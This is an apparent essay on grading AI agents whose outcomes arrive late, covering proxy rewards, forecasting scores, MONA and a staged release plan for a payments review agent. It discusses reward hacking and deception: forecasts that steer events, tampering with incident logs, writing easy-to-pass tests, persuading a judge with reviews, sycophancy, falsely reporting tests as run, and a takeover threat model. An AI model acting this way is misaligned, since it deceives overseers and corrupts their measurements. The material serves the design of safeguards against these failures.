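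The main comparison doesn't include the same model trained on outcomes, so it can't show that the rubric is the better reward. The argument about lucky guesses doesn't show this either, because luck averages out over many questions. In the example above, the average penalty is 0.21 for the sound forecast and 0.46 for the careless one. But grading more runs doesn't correct a judge that consistently overrates a certain style of reasoning.

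Chai and colleagues examined 150 runs on 30 questions and found that runs with reasoning errors predicted the right outcome about as often as runs without them. They conclude that outcomes can't reveal bad reasoning, but the errors may have mattered little to the forecasts, and 30 questions are too few to tell. They also prove that grading each stage reduces noise without changing what the model learns on average, but only if the rubric score matches the expected final reward. A developer can test that assumption on resolved questions by checking which rubric criteria go with better Brier scores, then drop those that don't.

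### Training on a proxy and testing on the real goal

Another way to avoid the wait is to train on an interim proxy and keep the real measurement for a final test. Samanta, Efroni and colleagues tried this with research agents in *Learning What to Investigate Next* (October 2026). One model decides what to investigate next, and a second carries out the investigation. The agents see a proxy score as they work, and a separate "gold" evaluation grades only their final submissions.

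The training rewards a decision for all the progress that follows it:

$$G_t = \bar{q}_T - \bar{q}_{t-1}$$

Here $\bar{q}_{t-1}$ is the best proxy score before decision $t$, and $\bar{q}_T$ is the best score by the end. If the best score rises from 0.40 to 0.70, the decision gets 0.30, even if its experiment failed and only ruled out a bad idea.

The table shows gold results for a version of the method that uses the same model to choose investigations and predict future progress. Each figure is out of 100.

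| Reward used in training | Formulas found | Physical laws found | Causal networks recovered | Neural network designs that beat the untrained agent's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 50 | 8 | 76 | not applicable |
| Final gold success or failure | 65 | 6 | 56 | 49 |
| Improvement in the proxy | 60 | 10 | 48 | 58 |

Training on the proxy raised three of the four gold results, but those gains are small enough that chance could explain them. The fourth result, on causal networks, changed the most, falling from 76 to 48. A bad proxy can't fully explain that fall, because training on the gold result also caused a large one. Another version of the method, which predicted progress with a separate model, recovered 84 networks after training on the same proxy.

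Samanta and colleagues also trained one agent on proxy scores from only the other three kinds of task, and it recovered 84 causal networks too. They report that this agent did better than the untrained one on all four kinds of task. The model's training to predict progress had already included the causal-network tasks, but its training to choose investigations had not.

The researchers acknowledge that they haven't established when improving a proxy will also improve the real goal. In the formula tasks, for example, a more complicated formula can fit the available data better but predict new data worse. Without the gold evaluation, a developer would count the better fit as progress. The gold evaluation also becomes less reliable each time a developer uses it to choose between training methods, because the winning method may have scored best by chance. The payments company could train on early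 signals, but it should save some of the 180-day outcomes for a single final comparison.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

The Brier score rewards honesty as long as the forecast can't affect the event. An honest forecast has an expected score of $q(1-q)$, where $q$ is the event's true probability, so a system that can push $q$ towards 0 or 1 can improve its score without forecasting any better.

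Suppose the manufacturer's strategy system can say that a competitor has a 30% chance of cutting its prices. The firm does nothing, the forecast is accurate, and the expected score is 0.21. If the system says 90% instead, the firm cuts its own prices first, and the competitor then follows with a probability of 90%. That forecast is also accurate, and its expected score is only 0.09. The system gets a better score for starting a price war. (The numbers are illustrative.)

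Scoring can also penalize a useful warning. If the payments agent gives a change a 60% chance of causing an outage and engineers fix the change in time to prevent it, the agent gets a penalty of 0.36. Training on that score would teach the agent to stop giving warnings that work.

People already influence the events they bet on. Manifold suggests that users bet "yes" on their own goals to motivate themselves. In October 2025, the chief executive of Coinbase ended an earnings call by reading out words that people had bet on. One example question in the FutureWorld benchmark is similarly about which words Google will say on its next earnings call. These cases show that some outcomes are easy to influence, but not that an AI system has learned to influence them to get a better score.

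An evaluator can test whether forecasts influence events by sealing a random half of the forecasts until the outcomes are known. If the predicted events happen more often when the firm has seen the forecast, the forecasts are probably helping to cause them. Training only on the sealed half removes the reward for influencing events through the forecast, but an agent that can send emails or change software can still affect them in other ways.

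### Tampering with a reward that arrives months later

A system can also raise its score by changing the record of what happened. Suppose the payments agent reviews a change that makes the monitoring software ignore short failures. If the change goes live, the incident log will contain fewer outages, and an agent trained on that log will get a higher reward for approving the change. Training can therefore strengthen the habit of approving such changes even if the agent doesn't intend to deceive anyone.

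In his post for Redwood Research, Greenblatt expects companies to train models on real use to stop them from producing work that only looks good. A model's reward would then depend on how its work turned out over a longer period, including whether anyone caught it cheating. He worries that a model that learns to seek this reward would have a reason to hide problems for longer, and possibly to interfere with the code or people that determine its reward. He argues that as the delay grows and models become more capable, taking control from humans could eventually become the most reliable way to secure the reward.

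Greenblatt has observed only the early part of this scenario, the overselling and unreported cheating. Other people have reported models using access keys they shouldn't or violating security boundaries. He writes that even a little scrutiny exposes the blatant cheating he sees today. Months-long tampering and any resulting takeover are predictions. His best guess for the period when AI takes over AI research is a less dramatic failure, in which capable systems do sloppy work that looks good.

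Late rewards may plausibly lead to long-range tampering, but they don't necessarily do so. They also give investigators more time to find the cheating, so their effect depends on whether investigators look. The payments company can keep the incident log where the agent can't edit it, and check a random sample of "clean" changes against customers' failed payments.

### Supervising each step, and what it costs

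Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose cutting the link between an action and its later rewards. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning trains each action on the sum of the rewards that follow it, as Samanta and colleagues do. MONA trains each action only on its immediate reward plus an overseer's present judgement of how useful the action will be later:

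$$\text{ordinary: } \sum_{u \ge t} r_u \qquad\qquad \text{MONA: } r_t + a_t$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $a_t$ is the overseer's approval. If a model tampers with a record today to get a higher reward in six months, training doesn't credit the tampering with that later reward, so it doesn't reinforce the plan unless the overseer approves of the tampering itself.

In one experiment with MONA, a model first writes tests for a program, then writes the program and is rewarded if it passes those tests. Ordinary training taught the model to write tests that were easy to pass. MONA avoided this because the reward for passing was not applied to the step in which the model wrote the tests. This is direct evidence that MONA can stop a two-step cheat, but not that it would stop one spread over months of real work.

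The drawback of MONA is that the model can't learn from a consequence the overseer fails to foresee. If no engineer thinks to check for expiring certificates, the payments agent won't learn to look for them from an outage in the fourth month. MONA also doesn't stop a model from fooling the overseer within a single step, the kind of failure that Greenblatt blames for much of today's misbehaviour.

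The company could recover some of the lost information by showing its overseers the 180-day outcomes to help them judge the next agent's steps better. Tampering with the incident log would then mislead the overseers and could still influence later training, so the log would need the same protection as if the company trained on it directly.

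## A grading plan for a slow task, from the first day to the final score

The payments company can combine these signals in a single plan that sets out what it may claim and decide on each date. Suppose all 800 changes the agent approves go live on day 0. (If they go live over several weeks, day 0 is the day the last one goes live.) All the company's and the research lab's numbers in this section are illustrative.

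The company first needs to set a limit on the agent's outage rate. An outage costs \$100,000 and holding back a change costs \$5,000, so approving a change is worthwhile only if the chance of an outage is below 5%. The company therefore gives the agent more work only when the evidence indicates that its outage rate is below 5%.

### The timetable

The ranges in the table are 95% intervals.

| Date | New evidence | What the company may claim | Uncertainty | Decision it may support |
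|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before day 0 | Backtest on changes newer than the model, and a frozen resolution rule | "The agent flagged 18 of 27 changes that caused outages." | 48% to 81%, and only for changes that engineers had approved | A limited release of 1,000 changes |
| Day 0 | Judge's grades, test logs, and the agent's forecasts for 7, 30 and 180 days | "The judge marked 60 of the 800 approvals as likely to cause an outage." | No outage rate yet | Starting the limited release, or withdrawing the agent over its conduct |
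| Day 7 | Rollbacks | "Engineers rolled back 32 changes (4%). Old records suggest a 4.9% outage rate." | 4.3% to 5.6%, if the old records still apply | Continuing or pausing the limited release |
| Day 30 | Outages in the first month | "Nine changes have caused outages, which suggests about 2.8% by day 180." | 1.3% to 5.3%, if 40% of outages again arrive in the first month | A wider release for low-risk changes, or withdrawal |
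| Day 180 | Outcomes of all approved changes | "25 of the 800 approvals (3.1%) caused an outage." | 2.1% to 4.6%, with nothing known about the 200 rejections | A wider release for similar changes, or withdrawal |

The company sets its day-30 thresholds before the trial starts. An outage rate of 5% would mean 40 outages in all, about 16 of them by day 30. If there are 8 or fewer by then, the whole interval is below 5% and the agent may review more low-risk changes. If there are 25 or more, the whole interval is above 5% and the company withdraws the agent. If there are 9 to 24, the company continues the trial unchanged. Nine outages therefore don't justify a wider release, even though the estimated rate of 2.8% is well below 5%.

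Meta's automated review system uses a similar series of gates. Adams and colleagues describe the rules for one group of sources, AI agents that follow preset instructions. Over the previous 60 days, a source must have had no production incidents, few reverts, few rejections by people and a minimum number of live changes. By default, a source can put through only changes in the lowest-risk 20%, or the lowest-risk 50% if it has a strong record. Daily caps limit the damage from a bad source, and engineers can still reject approved changes during a set waiting period.

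If the payments company's outages take as long to appear as they did in its earlier batches, a 60-day record would miss about 40% of them. That is a good reason to restrict any early expansion to low-risk changes.

### What the company learns on day 180

Once the outcomes are in, the company compares them with every earlier signal.

| Earlier signal | What it suggested | Result by day 180 |
|---|---|---|
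| Judge's grades | 60 risky approvals | 15 of the 60 caused outages (25%), as did 10 of the other 740 (1.4%) |
| Agent's forecasts | 16 outages | 25 outages, with a Brier score of 0.029 against 0.030 for a constant forecast of 2% |
| Rollbacks | 39 outages | 25 outages, 7 from the 32 changes rolled back and 18 from the other 768 |
| First-month outages | About 23 outages | 25 outages |

The rollback estimate had the narrowest interval, 4.3% to 5.6%, but the final rate of 3.1% was outside it. Sigerson and colleagues report the same problem on online platforms, where predicted outcomes often have much narrower intervals than measured ones. The interval accounts for random error but not for the possibility that the relationship between proxy and outcome has changed.

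Letting all 60 flagged changes go live to test the judge led to 15 outages, which cost \$1.5 million. Holding all 60 back would have cost \$300,000. The company could have released a random 20 of them, which would have caused about 5 outages and probably still shown that the flags predicted outages. For its next agent, it should hold back most of the flagged changes and release a random few to keep checking the judge.

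### Choosing which signals to rely on

How much the delay matters depends on when the company must decide and when it expects to replace the agent. If the outcome arrives before the decision, the company should wait for it. If it arrives after the decision but while the agent is still in use, the company can act on interim signals and correct the decision afterwards. If it arrives after the agent has been replaced, it is mainly useful for checking the judge and the proxy before the next trial.

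The precision of an estimated failure rate usually depends more on the number of failures than on the number of cases. With 10 observed outages, the 95% interval runs from about half the estimate to nearly double it, while with 100 it extends only about 20% either side.

*Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star* (Chou, 2026) calculates how to weight a proxy and an outcome when an experiment measures both. The outcome gets more weight in larger experiments, and the proxy gets more weight if the true effects on it have closely followed those on the outcome in past experiments. In one Netflix programme, the proxy was clicks and the outcome was plays. The best rule gave clicks 52% of the weight at the median experiment size of about 5 million users per group, and about 10% at 25 million.

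Relying on the proxy alone can become riskier as an experiment grows. In Chou's simulations, larger experiments more often led to launching changes that had no effect on the outcome, because they detected small effects on the proxy that didn't carry over. But the payments company shouldn't copy the Netflix weights. Chou estimated them from 15 experiments with 50 variants, and the company has only a few older agents. His method also maximises the average gain from launches, which is the wrong goal for someone trying to avoid rare, expensive failures.

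The harm a wrong release could do determines how strong the evidence must be. If engineers can undo a release within minutes and little goes wrong in the meantime, a good proxy result may justify expanding the release. If they can't undo the harm, good early results justify only more testing. If the harm could be catastrophic, the evaluator shouldn't run a trial release.

Finally, the company should prefer signals that the agent can't influence. The agent can't edit the incident log, but its written reasons may persuade the judge, so the judge should also grade the code without them. If the agent's forecasts might change what engineers do, the company should withhold a random half of them from the engineers.

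### When the signals disagree

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a release in which the company followed the wrong signals. An update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, did well in automated evaluations and a small user trial, but some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released the update because users seemed to like it, then began withdrawing it three days after the rollout was complete. The model had become sycophantic, meaning too eager to please, and would endorse users' doubts, anger and impulsive plans.

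The favourable results were weaker evidence than they looked. No evaluation before the release specifically tracked sycophancy, and OpenAI had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which are among the measures it uses in user trials. It has since committed to blocking releases because of proxy measurements or testers' impressions, even when the trial data look good. That seems sensible, although we can't tell from one bad release how often testers' unease is a false alarm.

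The payments company can adopt a similar policy by fixing these rules before day 0:

1. An observed outcome overrides every earlier prediction about the same change.
2. Before the outcomes arrive, one clearly bad signal is enough to stop a wider release, even if the others are good.
3. Withdrawal requires an outage rate above the limit or a serious failure of conduct, since a proxy can be wrong.
4. A good result on a signal that developers used in training isn't a reason to expand the release.
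5. When a bad signal stops a release, a named engineer has 14 days to look for the cause.

The second rule will sometimes delay a good agent. If four independent signals each have a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 19%. If delays are expensive, the company can lower each signal's false alarm rate to 1%, which reduces the combined chance to about 4% but makes real problems easier to miss.

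Suppose the company now builds a new version of the agent. The company randomly divides 2,000 changes between the old and new versions, and each version approves 800.

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Approvals the judge flagged on day 0 | 58 | 35 |
| Changes rolled back by day 7 | 34 | 57 |
| Approvals the judge flagged without seeing the agent's reasons | 59 | 55 |
| Outages by day 30 | 11 | 17 |

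The judge rates the new version higher, but engineers are rolling back more of its changes. If the versions were equally good, a gap as large as either of these would occur about one time in 70, so neither looks like noise. Under the second rule, the new version stays on limited release and the old one continues to do the rest of the work.

The engineer in charge has the judge grade the code again without the agent's written reasons. The new version's advantage almost disappears, which suggests that it mainly writes more convincing reviews.

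The extra rollbacks could still be harmless. Adams and colleagues note that some reverts are precautionary, and engineers may be quicker to undo changes approved by a version they don't trust. The company can prevent this by not telling them which version approved a change. The new version's faults may also appear sooner without being more numerous. This is the reverse of the earlier example, in which the 7-day proxy missed an agent's late faults.

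The first month's outages are inconclusive, because two equally good versions would differ by at least this much about one time in three, and 17 outages is between the thresholds of 8 and 25. The company therefore continues the limited release until day 180. If the new version has caused fewer outages by then, the company should record a false alarm and reconsider its rollback threshold.

### The same plan for a research agenda

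Suppose an AI safety lab asks an agent which of two alignment research agendas to fund. Agenda A would detect deception by reading a model's internal activity, and agenda B would train models to report their own mistakes. The agent recommends A. Nobody may ever know whether A was the better choice, but the lab can check several claims in the recommendation.

| Sentence in the recommendation | Dated claim | Probability | Resolves |
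|---|---|---|---|
| "The main result behind A is solid." | An independent team repeats the experiment and detects at least 80% of deceptive answers, with at most 5% false alarms | 0.75 | Day 60 |
| "The method will work on larger models." | It meets the same standard on a named model four times as large | 0.40 | Day 120 |
| "A's method is better than B's." | It scores higher on at least two of three named benchmarks | 0.65 | Day 180 |
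| "Other researchers will build on A." | At least five papers by other groups use the method | 0.50 | After two years |
| "A will do more to reduce the risk from advanced AI." | None | None | Possibly never |

The first three claims test parts of the argument for A, but a result can replicate and still not lead to useful work. The fourth measures only popularity. Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, avoid grading research choices by citations because citations take years to arrive and partly reflect a laboratory's visibility and connections. *IdeaTaste* (2026) offers a faster measure. Models write proposals from literature frozen at 2025, and the benchmark scores how closely these match papers from 2026. A close match shows that a model predicted what the field would work on, but the field may have chosen badly.

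The lab should write one list of steps that the agent must assess for both agendas, rather than let the agent choose which steps to include. Manchuliantsau found that deleting a risky step from a plan can raise its score, because a missing step has no cost and no chance of failure. He lists research directions as a possible use of his method but hasn't tested it on them.

Evaluators can score benchmark comparisons better than any other part of research judgement. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, collected pairs of published ideas and asked which one had done better on a set of benchmarks. On 45 pairs, the majority vote of five experts was right 48.9% of the time, about the same as guessing. The experts didn't agree very strongly. Individual experts agreed with the majority 75.1% of the time, while five people guessing at random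 would agree with their own majority about 69% of the time.

Wen and colleagues trained a version of GPT-4.1 on 6,000 older pairs and gave it access to earlier papers. It was right on 64.4% of the same 45 pairs and 77% of the full set of 1,585. Models without this training did about as well as chance. This is encouraging evidence that a model can learn to predict some research results, but the test covered ideas that researchers had already developed and published, not whole research agendas.

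The lab can now follow the earlier timetable with a few changes:

- Before day 0, it backtests the agent on pairs of ideas whose results came out after the model's release.
- On day 0, it freezes the recommendation and checks whether the agent described the cited papers correctly. It also asks five researchers for their own preferences before they see the agent's.
- Day 7 has no useful proxy, so the lab makes no new claim.
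- By day 60, the replication may justify continuing or stopping work on that result.
- By day 180, the benchmark results may justify moving some money between the agendas.

The lab should fund a small pilot of both agendas, because otherwise B will produce no results to compare. The team repeating the experiment should work independently of the agent and not see its forecasts.

Four claims are far too few to judge the agent as a forecaster. Even if all four probabilities are exactly right, its expected Brier score is 0.226, compared with 0.25 for answering 50% every time. The lab would need roughly 270 similar, independent claims for an 80% chance of detecting that difference.

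The final choice between A and B is still a matter of judgement. The lab should at least ask the agent twice, with the agendas in opposite orders. Trehan and Chopra did this with eight models and 80 pairs of research directions. Each pair contained one direction that a paper's authors had recommended and one plausible alternative. Depending on the model, swapping the order changed the choice in 12.5% to 28.7% of pairs. Models chose the recommended direction both times in 45.0% to 67.5% of pairs and the alternative both times in 15.0% to 36.2%. They report these figures as preferences and don't count choosing the alternative as an error.

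Giving the agent more time to think may not help. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) tested models on choices within long tasks and found that a larger reasoning budget didn't improve their accuracy, perhaps because the deciding evidence appeared only later in the task. The lab would probably do better to spend the money on a pilot than on a longer analysis.

### The reporting form

The top of the form lists the system's version, the date, the resolution rule, the person who applies it, and the decision the lab or company has made. The evaluator issues a new form on each date in the timetable and keeps the old ones. The form below covers both examples as of day 30. It has no total, because adding observed outages to researchers' opinions would give a number with no clear meaning.

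| Failure category | Signal | Resolution date | Failures so far | Share still open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved a change that had failed an automated test | Test log | Day 0 | 30 of 800 | 0% |
| Reported running tests that it had not run | Log of the agent's actions | Day 0 | 10 of 1,000 | 0% |
| Approved a change that caused an outage | Incident log, with the judge's flags and rollbacks as interim signals | Day 180 | 9 of 800 | 99% (791 changes) |
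| Rejected a harmless change | Judge's opinion | None while the rejection stands | None observed, 20 rejections disputed | 100% (200 changes) |
| Misdescribed a paper in the agenda recommendation | Comparison with the paper | Day 0 | 1 of 14 papers | 0% |
| Made inaccurate forecasts about the agendas | Brier score on the dated claims | Day 60 to two years | Not yet known | 100% (4 claims) |
| Recommended the weaker agenda | Researchers' preferences | None | None observed, 2 of 5 researchers preferred B | 100% (1 recommendation) |
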